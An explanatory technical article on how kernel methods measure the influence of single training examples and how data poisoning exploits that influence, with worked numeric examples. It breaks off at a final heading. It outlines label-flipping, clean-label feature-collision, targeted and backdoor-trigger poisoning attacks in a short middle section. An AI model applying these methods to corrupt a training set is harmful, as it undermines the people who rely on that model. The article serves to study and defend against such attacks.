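# How data-dependent kernels affect a model's sensitivity to single training examples and to data poisoning

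## What are kernels, influence and data poisoning?

In machine learning, a kernel is a function that takes two inputs, such as two images, and returns a number that measures how similar they are. Kernel methods use these numbers to predict the label of a new input from the labels of known examples. In the textbook case, an analyst chooses the kernel before looking at the training data. In other cases, including many neural networks, the training data help determine the kernel. Such a kernel is called data-dependent, and removing one example from the training set may change the similarity between two other inputs.

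The difference matters for both influence and data poisoning. Influence is how much a prediction depends on a single training example. Data poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with training examples to change what the model learns. A little linear algebra is enough to describe both.

### Kernels and the Gram matrix

In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) define a kernel as a symmetric function k(x, x′) for which the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and coefficients c₁, …, cₙ. This condition guarantees that each input can be represented by a list of features, possibly infinitely long, so that k(x, x′) is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The simplest kernel is the inner product of the inputs themselves,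 xᵀx′. Another common kernel, the squared-exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth γ.

The Gram matrix is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs. The usual letter is G when the similarities are plain inner products and K for a general kernel. Take three training inputs with three coordinates each: x₁ = (1, 0, 0), x₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and x₃ = (0, 0, 1). Under the plain inner product, x₁ and x₂ are close to each other and x₃ has nothing in common with either:

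```
      1     0.8   0
K  =  0.8   1     0
      0     0     1
```

An eigenvector of such a matrix is a vector v that the matrix only scales, so that Kv = μv, where the number μ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying K by (1, 1, 0) gives (1.8, 1.8, 0), so (1, 1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.8. The other two eigenvectors are (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.2.

An eigenvector of K has one entry per training example, so it describes a pattern across the training set. In (1, 1, 0) the first two examples rise together; in (1, −1, 0) one rises as the other falls. With plain inner products each pattern also corresponds to a direction among the inputs, and the eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates of the training inputs along that direction. Along (3, 1, 0)/√10, x₁ and x₂ both have coordinate 0.95, and the squares add up to 1.8. Along (1, −3, 0)/√10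 their coordinates are 0.32 and −0.32, and the squares add up to only 0.2. Large eigenvalues therefore mark directions in which the training data vary together, and small ones mark directions in which the data hardly vary at all. The "correlation structure" of a training set is this whole collection of directions and eigenvalues. (A statistician would normally subtract the average input first. The same calculation then gives the principal components.)

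The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest non-zero one, here 1.8/0.2 = 9. The definition excludes zeros because a plain Gram matrix has zero eigenvalues whenever there are more training examples than input coordinates. A high condition number means the data cover some directions far more thoroughly than others.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression picks the function f that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

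Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The sum measures the error on the training labels yᵢ. The norm ‖f‖ grows as f becomes less smooth, and the ridge parameter λ > 0 sets the price of that roughness. Kanagawa and colleagues write the error as an average over the n examples, so their solution contains nλ where λ stands here. They prove that the best f is always a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs, even when the kernel's feature list is infinite. Solving for the weights gives

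A = (K + λI)⁻¹,  α = Ay,  f(x) = k(x)ᵀα

where I is the identity matrix, y is the list of training labels, and k(x) is the list of similarities between a new input x and each training input.

Suppose the three examples above have labels 2, 1 and 3, and λ = 0.2. Then K + λI is K with 1.2 in place of 1 on the diagonal, and its inverse A has the rows (1.5, −1, 0), (−1, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.83). The first weight is α₁ = 1.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 2, and the other two are calculated the same way. The prediction for the new input x = (0.6, 0, 0.8) is as follows.

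| Training example | Label | Weight α | Similarity to x | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| x₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.48 | −0.24 |
| x₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Prediction f(x) | | | | 2.96 |

The weight on x₂ is negative even though its label is positive, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly alike but their labels differ by 1, and only the small difference between the inputs can account for that gap. Multiplying by A divides the labels' component along each eigenvector by μ + λ. The part that the first two labels share, 1.5, has eigenvalue 1.8, so A divides it by 2. Their disagreement, ±0.5, has eigenvalue 0.2, so A divides it by 0.4, which magnifies it to ±1.25. The weights are therefore 0.75 + 1.25 = 2 on x₁ and 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5 on x₂. A larger λ reduces the magnification, because the divisor can never fall below λ.

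### Influence

The influence of a training example is how much the model's prediction would change if the example were absent or different. Koh and Liang (2017) study both cases in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. With only three examples, we can measure the effect of removing each one by refitting the model. Without x₁ the prediction at x drops from 2.96 to 2.40, without x₂ it rises to 3.00, and without x₃ it drops to 0.96. For a fixed kernel, a closed formula gives the same numbers without refitting. The effect of changing a label is easier to compute, because f(x) = k(x)ᵀAy is a weighted sum of the labels. At this x the labels of x₁, x₂ and x₃ have weights of 0.42, 0.12 and 0.67, so raising the label of x₁ by 1 raises the prediction by 0.42. Changing an input is more complicated, because it changes a whole row and column of K.

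Whether a training example helps or harms a prediction depends on the true label of the test input. A common convention defines influence as the loss ½(f(x) − y)² at the test input without the example minus the loss with it, so a positive number means the example helped. If the true label of x is 3, the influence of x₁ is 0.18, that of x₂ is −0.0008 and that of x₃ is 2.08. The example x₂ is very slightly harmful, though nothing is wrong with its label. Koh and Liang found the same effect in a model that separates handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, where many of the training images that hurt the prediction on a test image of a 7 were 7s themselves. They also point out that influence tends to be higher for an example that pulls the model in a direction of little variation, because moving that way raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly. This is a more general form of the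 small-eigenvalue effect from the worked example.

The idea comes from the study of outliers in regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, reproduce a classic figure in which all the points lie along the line y = 2x except one at x = 5, y = 1.2. A line fitted to all the points by ordinary least squares predicts every training label poorly. A single point can move a least-squares fit by any amount if it lies far enough out. A ridge penalty makes the fit less sensitive to labels but does not bound the effect, because the prediction still changes in proportion to a label, however extreme it is.

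Hammoudeh and Lowd call the effect of one training example on one test prediction pointwise influence, and distinguish it from the influence of a group. Related examples can have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. For instance, if two training examples are near-copies, removing one leaves the other to support the prediction, so the support disappears only when both are removed. An attacker who can plant many examples can exploit this.

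### Data poisoning

Poisoning happens before or during training, unlike evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to the finished model without changing the model itself. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a poisoning attacker must control a subset of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. This is a realistic assumption for data from the open web. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, cites earlier work showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of images and captions, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

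*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes labels, changes inputs, or does both or adds fabricated examples. In the worked example, changing the label of x₃ from 3 to 1 lowers the prediction at x from 2.96 to 1.63. An attacker who cannot change labels might instead use a clean-label attack, such as moving the input x₂ to x and leaving its label at 1, which lowers the prediction to 2.09 after refitting. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the equivalent for images, known as feature collision. The attacker alters a training image so slightly that it still matches its label to a human, but its internal features in the network are close to those of the image the attacker wants misclassified.

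The other distinction concerns the aim:

- An untargeted attack degrades accuracy across many inputs. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from messages marked as spam but full of words from legitimate email. It then gives real correspondence a higher spam score.
- A targeted attack changes the output on particular inputs, for instance how a speech recogniser classifies one person's utterance of one digit.
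- A backdoor acts only on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker plants the association in training and adds the trigger to an input later, so NIST lists control of both training and test data among its requirements.

Whether an attacker changes inputs, labels or both does not determine the attack's aim. Most backdoors alter both, but Zhao and colleagues cite one that alters only labels, and NIST also lists clean-label backdoors, which leave labels unchanged.

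### How neural networks relate to kernels

A kernel can be computed from an ordinary neural network, even though the network's design doesn't specify one. For a given input, the gradient of the network's output lists how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each parameter. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that when this number is large, a training step that changes the prediction on one input tends to change the prediction on the other in a related direction. The NTK values for all pairs of training inputs form a Gram matrix. Under gradient descent with very small steps and squared error, the remaining error along each eigenvector of this matrix shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, as long as the matrix stays fixed. With the three-example matrix above,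 the error that x₁ and x₂ share would decay at nine times the rate of the difference between their errors.

The matrix can change during training because the gradients depend on the parameters, which training updates. In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the network is so wide that each parameter barely moves and the NTK stays nearly constant. Training then behaves like kernel regression, with a kernel that comes from the architecture and the random starting parameters. In feature learning, the NTK changes substantially as the network's internal representation adapts to the task. Zhao treats the kernel regime as a rigorous reference case but warns that it doesn't fully account for practical networks, because the proofs can require enormous widths and a fixed kernel cannot describe how new features form.

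### From a fixed kernel to a learned one

The matrix K always depends on the training data, since its entries are similarities between training inputs, but the function k that computes those similarities may not. Removing x₃ from the worked example took a row and a column out of K but left the similarity between x₁ and x₂ at 0.8, and all the influence values above relied on that. With a data-dependent kernel, removing x₃ could change the 0.8 too. In a network that learns features, training makes the kernel depend on the data. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) analyses a simplified attention layer whose kernel depends on the data by definition, because the similarity of any two inputs is a sum with terms from every pair of training inputs. With kernels like these, a training example can affect a prediction through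 its own label and also by changing the similarities among all the other examples.

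## How much can one example move a prediction when the kernel is fixed?

In kernel ridge regression with a fixed kernel, removing a training example changes a prediction by exactly the product of two numbers: the weight of the example's label in that prediction, and the error the model would make on that label if it were trained without that example.

### Removing one example

The prediction f(x) = k(x)ᵀAy is a weighted sum of the labels, so raising yᵢ by one unit moves it by that label's weight, wᵢ = [Ak(x)]ᵢ. Removing the example is harder to analyse, because it takes a row and a column out of K and so changes A. Rifkin and Lippert, in *Notes on Regularized Least Squares*, get around this with a substitution:

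1. Train on every example except i, and call the resulting function f₋ᵢ.
2. Put example i back, but give it the label f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) instead of yᵢ. The function f₋ᵢ fits this label perfectly, so the extra example adds nothing to its cost. Since f₋ᵢ was already the best function for the other examples, it is also the best one for the enlarged set.
3. Removing example i therefore has the same effect as changing its label from yᵢ to f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), and a label change moves the prediction by wᵢ per unit.

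In symbols, f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = wᵢ(yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ)). The bracket is the leave-one-out error, and a little algebra gives it without refitting. At the point x = xᵢ, the label weight is the i-th diagonal entry of KA, which we can call hᵢ. The equation then says that f(xᵢ) − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is hᵢ times the leave-one-out error, so the ordinary training error yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the remaining fraction, 1 − hᵢ. Because KA = I − λA, the training error equals λαᵢ and 1 − hᵢ equals λAᵢᵢ. Dividing one by the other cancels λ and leaves αᵢ/Aᵢᵢ, so that

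f(x) − f₋ᵢ(x) = [Ak(x)]ᵢ · αᵢ/Aᵢᵢ

Every term on the right-hand side comes from a single fit to the full training set. The derivation needs a fixed kernel because step 3 treats removing an example as only changing its label. For the three training examples used earlier, with λ = 0.2 and the new input x = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the formula gives the following.

| Example | Label weight wᵢ | Leave-one-out error αᵢ/Aᵢᵢ | Effect on f(x) | Contribution αᵢk(xᵢ, x) |
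|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.42 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.12 | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| x₃ | 0.67 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Subtracting each effect from the full prediction of 2.96 gives the values found earlier by refitting.

The last column shows a different way to divide up a prediction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, propose axioms for explaining predictions by training examples, and prove that every explanation satisfying them has the form αᵢk(xᵢ, x) for some weights α and kernel k. These contributions can add up to the prediction, as they do here, but they don't measure how removing an example changes it. Without x₁, the weight α₂ rises from −0.5 to 0.83, because x₂ now accounts for the direction that the two inputs share. This increase makes up for more than half of the 1.2 that x₁ contributed. The two measures agree for x₃, which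 shares no direction with the other inputs.

### What determines the weight and the error

The label weights in Ak(x) are the coefficients that best rebuild x (or its features, for a general kernel) as a combination of the training inputs, with a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. Without the penalty, the weights would be 0.6, 0 and 0.8, because x = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₃ exactly. The label of x₂ would then have no weight, even though the similarity between x₂ and x is 0.48. The penalty favours spreading the coefficients over similar inputs, so the label of x₂ has a weight of 0.12 when λ = 0.2.

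Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, prove the same product formula for λ = 0, when the model fits every training label exactly. They call the label weight feature alignment. To compute it, they take the features of example i, subtract the part that the other training examples can reproduce, and measure how much of the remainder is shared by x. The alignment of two inputs therefore depends on the rest of the training set, even though the kernel is fixed.

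They use the formula to explain why models memorise irrelevant details. In their experiments, they surround each training image with a background of noise and then query the trained model with the noise alone. They prove that, under certain conditions on the data, the alignment between an image and its bare background is close to a positive constant γ for two fixed kernels, the NTK and the kernel of a network with a random, untrained first layer. Training on the image therefore moves the prediction on the background towards the image's label by about γ times the leave-one-out error, although the background contains no information about the label.

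The second factor, the leave-one-out error, connects sensitivity with accuracy. Its square, averaged over random training sets, is the expected squared error on new data of a model trained on n − 1 examples. Rifkin and Lippert therefore recommend using it to choose λ, and *Generalization through the Lens of Leave-one-out Error* (2022) applies the closed formula to neural networks in the kernel regime to estimate test error with little compute. So, for the same label weights, a model that predicts new data poorly depends more on each training example.

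The formula also covers changes to an input, because moving an input is the same as removing one example and adding another. The earlier clean-label attack moved x₂ to x and kept its label of 1. Removing the old x₂ raises the prediction to 3.00. The new example then has a leave-one-out error of 1 − 3 = −2 and a label weight of 0.45 at its own position, so adding it lowers the prediction by 0.91, to 2.09.

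### Leverage

hᵢ is the leverage of example i, the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + λI)⁻¹. It is how far the fit at xᵢ moves when yᵢ changes by one unit. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it depends on the inputs and on λ but not on the labels. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) call the equivalent quantity in a network's features "self-influence" and test it as a score for finding mislabelled examples.

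A bad label on a high-leverage example can go unnoticed if you look only at training errors. In the worked example, the model trained without x₃ misses its label by 3. Because x₃ has a leverage of 0.83, including it in training reduces that error to 0.5.

Correlation among the training inputs sets the leverage. Let vᵢ be the part of the self-similarity k(xᵢ, xᵢ) that the other training inputs cannot account for:

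vᵢ = k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − k₋ᵢᵀ(K₋ᵢ + λI)⁻¹k₋ᵢ,  hᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ)

Here k₋ᵢ lists the similarities between xᵢ and the other training inputs, and K₋ᵢ is the Gram matrix of those other inputs. No other training input resembles x₃, so v₃ = 1 and its leverage is 1/1.2 = 0.83. The similarity between x₁ and x₂ lowers v₁ by 0.53, from 1 to 0.47, so the leverage of x₁ is 0.47/0.67 = 0.70.

Duplicates show the effect most clearly. Suppose c training inputs are identical, with a self-similarity of 1 and zero similarity to the rest of the training set. Their block of K is all ones, so the fitted value at their shared position is the sum of their labels divided by c + λ. Each copy therefore has a leverage of 1/(c + λ). The next table uses λ = 0.1 and starts with every label at +1.

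| | Isolated point (c = 1) | One of ten copies (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| Prediction at that position | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Change after flipping one label to −1 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| Prediction after the flip | −0.91 | 0.79 |

A classifier that goes by the sign of f would change its answer at the isolated point and keep it at the ten copies.

The smaller λ is, the more alike two inputs must be to share leverage. If two unit-length inputs have a similarity of 0.8 and λ = 0.2, each has a leverage of 0.70. With λ = 0.01, each has 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an isolated point, because the model can fit the small difference between them almost perfectly. The model must give exact copies the same prediction, so a pair of them would still have a leverage of only 0.50 each.

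### Strong and weak directions

The same sharing takes place along each of the directions given by the eigenvectors of K. Let sᵢⱼ be the coordinate of training input xᵢ along direction j, and tⱼ the coordinate of the new input x. The eigenvalue μⱼ is the sum of the squares of sᵢⱼ over the training set. Expanding A in its eigenvectors, as Rifkin and Lippert do, gives

[Ak(x)]ᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼtⱼ/(μⱼ + λ),  hᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ)

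For a general kernel, the coordinates are those of the inputs' features. The examples' leverages along any one direction add up to μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ), which is less than 1 however many examples there are. If a thousand examples have similar coordinates along a strong direction, each has a leverage of about a thousandth along it. An example that is the only one to extend along a direction has all of the leverage there, and its label alone determines the fit along that direction.

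A single example's leverage depends on its share of the squared coordinates and on how μⱼ compares with λ. A small eigenvalue therefore does not always mean that a few examples have most of the leverage. A hundred examples with a coordinate of 0.1 each produce an eigenvalue of 1, as does one example with a coordinate of 1, but each of the hundred has only a hundredth of the leverage.

The ridge parameter mostly shrinks the contributions of the weak directions. The next table splits the weight of x₁'s label at x = (0.6, 0, 0.8) between the two directions that x₁ and x₂ span.

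| Direction | Eigenvalue μ | Weight at λ = 0 | Weight at λ = 0.2 | Weight at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, (3, 1, 0)/√10 | 1.8 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Weak, (1, −3, 0)/√10 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

With no penalty, the weak direction supplies half of the weight, even though x₁ and x both have small coordinates along it (0.32 and 0.19). Setting λ = 0.2 removes a tenth of the strong direction's contribution and half of the weak direction's. The strong direction loses a comparable fraction only when λ is about as large as the strong eigenvalue. The penalty does not depend on whether a label is harmful or useful, so it also suppresses any real pattern along a weak direction.

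Although leverage never exceeds 1, a label can have a weight above 1 at other inputs. Suppose that a single training example has a coordinate of 0.1 along some direction, that no other example extends along it, and that λ = 0.01. The example then has a leverage of 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 from that direction. At a new input whose coordinate there is 1, and which shares nothing else with the example, the label has a weight of 0.1/0.02 = 5. The model is extrapolating from a point near the origin to one ten times as far out, so any change in the label changes the new prediction by five times as much. The ridge parameter limits the label's weight to at most √k(x, x)/(2√λ), which is also 5 in this case.

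### Near-duplicates as a group

The substitution used for one example also works for a group S. Removing the group changes the prediction by the sum of wᵢ(yᵢ − f₋S(xᵢ)) over its members, where f₋S is the function trained without any of them. The label weights wᵢ are the same as for single examples, but the errors can be much larger because each member's label is now predicted without the other members' labels.

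For ten copies with the label +1 and λ = 0.1, the model trained on nine of them predicts 0.989 at their position. The leave-one-out error of the tenth is 0.011, so removing it changes the prediction by 0.099 × 0.011, or about 0.001. Removing all ten reduces the prediction to zero. Each copy's error is then 1, and the total change is 10 × 0.099 × 1 = 0.99, which is 91 times the sum of the ten separate effects.

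Unlike removals, label changes have effects that add up, because f(x) is linear in the labels. Flipping m of the ten labels gives a prediction of (10 − 2m)/10.1, so it takes six flips to make the prediction negative. One flip moves the prediction by 0.20, nearly two hundred times as much as removing the same example. A removal test can therefore rate an example as unimportant even when changing its label would matter a good deal. The same arithmetic applies to copies that an attacker plants.

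### Bounds that hold for every training set

Leverage describes one particular training set. Other results limit the effect of an example for all training sets at once, in exchange for conditions on the kernel and the loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define an algorithm as uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on any possible test example by at most β. They prove such a bound for kernel methods under these conditions:

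- The kernel is bounded, meaning that k(x, x) ≤ κ² for every input. The squared-exponential kernel satisfies this with κ = 1. Plain inner products do so only if the inputs have limited length.
- The loss is convex in the prediction, and its slope never exceeds some number L. A loss with limited slope is called Lipschitz.
- The method minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ̄‖f‖² with λ̄ > 0.

Their bound is β ≤ L²κ²/(2λ̄n). Kernel ridge regression as written here sums the losses instead of averaging them, so λ = nλ̄ and the bound becomes L²κ²/(2λ). The often-quoted rate of 1/n therefore assumes that λ grows in proportion to the number of examples. If λ stays the same while the training set grows, the bound doesn't improve.

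The proof bounds Δ, the difference between the functions fitted with and without example i. Both functions minimise nearly the same objective, and the penalty curves upwards equally in every direction, so ‖Δ‖² is at most L|Δ(xᵢ)|/(2λ). Because the kernel is bounded, |Δ(xᵢ)| ≤ κ‖Δ‖. It follows that ‖Δ‖ ≤ κL/(2λ), and no prediction can move by more than κ²L/(2λ). Multiplying by the slope L again bounds the change in the loss. The proof uses the same norm for both functions, so it also assumes that the kernel does not change.

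Squared loss satisfies the slope condition only within a limited range, because its slope 2|f(x) − y| grows with the error. *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio, 2009) therefore allows it only when the labels are bounded. For labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff use a slope of 2B and obtain β ≤ 2κ²B²/λ. That slope is correct only if the predictions also stay between 0 and B, which kernel ridge regression does not guarantee. Their lemma allows predictions as large as κB/√λ̄, so 2B(1 + κ/√λ̄) is a safe slope. This gives the bound a larger constant, but for fixed λ̄ it still shrinks as 1/n.

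Such bounds can be very loose because they must cover the worst training set. With κ = 1, λ = 0.1 and a slope of 2, the bound on how far one removal can move a prediction is 10. In the duplicates example, where the slope never exceeds 2, removing the isolated point moves the prediction by 0.91 and removing one of ten copies moves it by 0.001. Uniform stability alone is also of little use for classification. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss just counts mistakes, β must be either 0 or 1, because a tiny change in f can flip the predicted class when f is close to zero. They bound the change in f instead, and count a prediction as secure only if it is some distance from zero.

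### Extreme labels and isolated points

Limiting the effect of arbitrarily large labels requires a loss other than squared loss. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2007) studies the effect of moving a vanishingly small fraction of the data to a point (x, y). For smooth losses, the part of the effect that depends on this point is the slope of the loss at (x, y) times a factor that depends only on x and is bounded if the kernel is bounded. With a squared-exponential kernel and unrestricted labels, the influence is therefore bounded exactly when the loss is Lipschitz. Logistic loss is Lipschitz because its slope levels off for large errors, but the slope of squared loss keeps growing, so an extreme label can have an unlimited effect in ridge regression.

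They also prove a bound for finite training sets that does not require a smooth loss. With a bounded kernel and a Lipschitz loss, adding one example changes the fitted function by at most 2κL/λ in norm, so no prediction changes by more than 2κ²L/λ. This holds for any input and any label. (They too use an averaged loss and keep λ̄ fixed, so λ here is nλ̄ for the enlarged set.)

Their simulation compares squared loss with the ε-insensitive loss, which ignores errors smaller than ε and grows linearly beyond that. They generated 101 points with inputs from −5 to 5 and labels equal to the input plus noise. With a squared-exponential kernel, the two losses gave almost the same curve. When they moved one point to (−2, 100), the squared-loss curve changed much more than the ε-insensitive curve.

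The choice of kernel also matters. A further experiment added up to three copies of the point (100, 0) to the original data, using the ε-insensitive loss throughout. The fit with a plain inner-product kernel changed greatly, because that kernel makes an input of 100 very similar to all the others, only on a larger scale. The fit with a squared-exponential kernel was stable over the original data, because under that kernel the similarity between 100 and any input below 5 is practically zero.

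Christmann and Steinwart conclude that, even with a Lipschitz loss, a single added point can have a large effect on predictions where there are few or no training data, if the kernel is flexible enough. We can illustrate this with the duplicates example by replacing squared loss with the absolute loss |f(x) − y|, again with λ = 0.1 and all labels initially +1.

| Change | Squared loss | Absolute loss |
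|---|---|---|
| Isolated point, label set to 1,000 | Prediction 909 | Prediction 5 |
| Isolated point, label flipped to −1 | Prediction moves by 1.82 | Prediction moves by 2 |
| One of ten copies, label flipped to −1 | Prediction moves by 0.20 | No change |

The absolute loss limits how far an absurd label can move the prediction. When nine of ten copies of an input have the same label, it also keeps the tenth from pulling the prediction away from that label. At the isolated point, however, it fits an ordinary label exactly, so a plausible but false label has slightly more effect there than under squared loss.

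## What changes when the kernel is computed from the training data?

With a data-dependent kernel, a training example influences the model in two ways. Its direct effect is the influence it would have if the kernel stayed fixed, and its kernel effect comes from changing the kernel. The two effects sometimes add up and sometimes partly cancel.

### Which data the kernel uses

Some data-dependent kernels use only the training inputs. Others also use the labels, so changing one label can change the similarity between two inputs. In the table, k₀ is a fixed starting kernel, and a hat marks anything chosen by training or tuning.

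| Kernel | Formula for k(x, x′) | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised attention | xᵀC²x′, where C = Σᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ | Inputs |
| Graph kernel | k₀(x, x′) − k₀(x)ᵀ(I + MK₀)⁻¹Mk₀(x′) | Inputs |
| Tuned bandwidth | exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ̂²) | Inputs and labels |
| Deep kernel learning | k₀(φ̂(x), φ̂(x′)) | Inputs and labels |
| NTK of a trained network | ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′) at the trained parameters | Inputs and labels |

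Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, replaces each input with a weighted sum of inputs, giving more weight to those that resemble it. The usual version passes the similarities through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. Minoza and colleagues leave out the softmax and the trainable parameters, so each xᵢ becomes Σⱼ(xᵢᵀxⱼ)xⱼ. Their sum runs over the whole training set, rather than over the words of a single text as it would in a language model.

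Sindhwani, Niyogi and Belkin proposed the graph kernel in 2005. It starts from a graph that links neighbouring inputs, and the matrix M is computed from this graph. If v lists the values of f at the inputs, vᵀMv is large when those values differ between linked inputs. Adding vᵀMv to the usual penalty ‖f‖² produces the kernel in the table, which makes inputs in the same cluster more similar than they were under k₀.

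Labels usually affect the kernel through tuning. Christmann, Xiang and Zhou (2017), in *Total stability of kernel methods*, point out that the kernel used in practice often comes from a grid search or an iterative procedure, and may only approximate the ideal one. Deep kernel learning goes further, passing each input through a network φ̂ that is fitted together with the predictor. Recursive feature machines also learn the kernel, but without a network. They fit a kernel predictor, find the input directions that affect its output most, and refit with more weight on those directions.

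If a kernel is computed only from the inputs, changing a label has no kernel effect. An unlabelled input can still change the kernel, and its influence is then entirely a kernel effect.

### The two routes

A small change in the training data can alter three things: the labels y, the similarities k(x) between the new input and the training inputs, and the similarities K among the training inputs. Since A is the inverse of K + λI, differentiating A(K + λI) = I gives dA = −A dK A. The product rule applied to f(x) = k(x)ᵀAy then gives

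df(x) = k(x)ᵀA dy + dk(x)ᵀα − k(x)ᵀA dK α

The term with dy is the effect of changing labels while all similarities stay the same. The other two terms contain the effect of changing similarities. The last term multiplies the change in each entry Kᵢⱼ by wᵢαⱼ, where wᵢ is the label weight [Ak(x)]ᵢ. A change in the similarity of two training inputs therefore matters most when one has a large label weight at x and the other has a large coefficient α.

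Both the direct effect and the kernel effect contribute to dk(x) and dK. Moving the input xᵢ under a fixed kernel changes one entry of k(x) and one row and column of K, which is part of the direct effect. The kernel effect is the change caused by a change in the function k itself, and it can appear in every entry. With 1,000 training examples, moving one input can alter 1,999 of the million entries of K under a fixed kernel, and all of them under a data-dependent kernel.

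### Linearised attention cubes the Gram matrix

Because Σⱼ(xᵢᵀxⱼ)xⱼ equals Cxᵢ, linearised attention multiplies every input by the matrix C = XᵀX, where the rows of X are the training inputs. The kernel is the inner product of the results, (Cx)ᵀ(Cx′) = xᵀC²x′. For the training inputs themselves, the Gram matrix is

K = XC²Xᵀ = (XXᵀ)(XXᵀ)(XXᵀ) = G³

Cubing a symmetric matrix keeps its eigenvectors and cubes its eigenvalues, so it also cubes the condition number. In the three-example matrix from earlier, the eigenvalues 1.8, 1 and 0.2 become 5.83, 1 and 0.008, and the condition number rises from 9 to 729.

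Minoza and colleagues also write each entry of G³ as a sum over chains, (xᵢᵀxₖ)(xₖᵀxₗ)(xₗᵀxⱼ), that lead from xᵢ to xⱼ through two training inputs. These chains can make two inputs similar even if their inner product is zero, as with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). If a and b are the only training inputs, C is the identity matrix and their similarity stays at zero. Adding m = (0.71, 0.71) to the training set raises it to 1.5, while the similarity of a to itself is 2.5.

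The resulting predictor is still linear in x, but the penalty on a linear function θᵀx is now θᵀC⁻²θ instead of θᵀθ. The new penalty penalizes slopes lightly along directions where the training data vary a lot and heavily along the other directions.

The direct effect and the kernel effect combine differently for different examples. The next table shows the effect of removing x₂ from the earlier worked example, with λ = 0.2, labels 2, 1 and 3, and the new input x = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

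| Examples in the fit | Inputs used to compute C | Prediction at x |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2.88 |
| x₁, x₃ | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 3.12 |
| x₁, x₃ | x₁, x₃ | 3.00 |

With the kernel held fixed, x₂ lowers the prediction by 0.24. Its effect on the kernel raises the prediction by 0.12, so the overall effect is −0.12. The leave-one-out formula from the previous section uses a single kernel matrix throughout, so it gives −0.24 and misses the correction. (Under plain inner products, the effect of x₂ was −0.04.)

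For a removal like this, the split between the direct effect and the kernel effect depends on which kernel we hold fixed. If we hold fixed the kernel computed from x₁ and x₃ alone, the direct effect is −0.09 and the kernel effect is −0.03. The total is the same, but the kernel effect has changed sign. For very small changes, both choices give the same split. From here on, we calculate the direct effect by holding fixed the kernel computed from the full training set.

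Moving one training input can change the similarity between two other inputs when the kernel is computed from the training data, but not when the kernel is fixed, as with (xᵀx′)³. Suppose all inputs have length 1, μ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and one training input moves by a small distance ε. Minoza and colleagues show that no similarity involving that input changes by more than 6μ₁²ε. The kernel formula gives a tighter limit for the similarity between two other inputs, because the move changes C by at most 2ε and therefore C² by at most about 4μ₁ε. When μ₁ is large, this limit is much smaller than the one for the moved input's similarities, but it applies to far more pairs of inputs.

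Stacking layers is one of two details that limit how well G³ describes an actual attention model. Minoza and colleagues state that k layers turn G into G²ᵏ⁺¹. This is correct if every layer computes its weights from the original inputs. If each layer computes them from the previous layer's output, the cubing repeats, and two layers give G⁹.

The other is normalisation. The experiments rescale each Cxᵢ to length 1 before passing it to a small network, so the kernel is not exactly G³. Rescaling removes the growth in the length of Cxᵢ but keeps its change of direction. In the worked example, the similarity between x₁ and x₂ is 0.8 under plain inner products and 0.997 after attention and rescaling.

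### Adding one more copy

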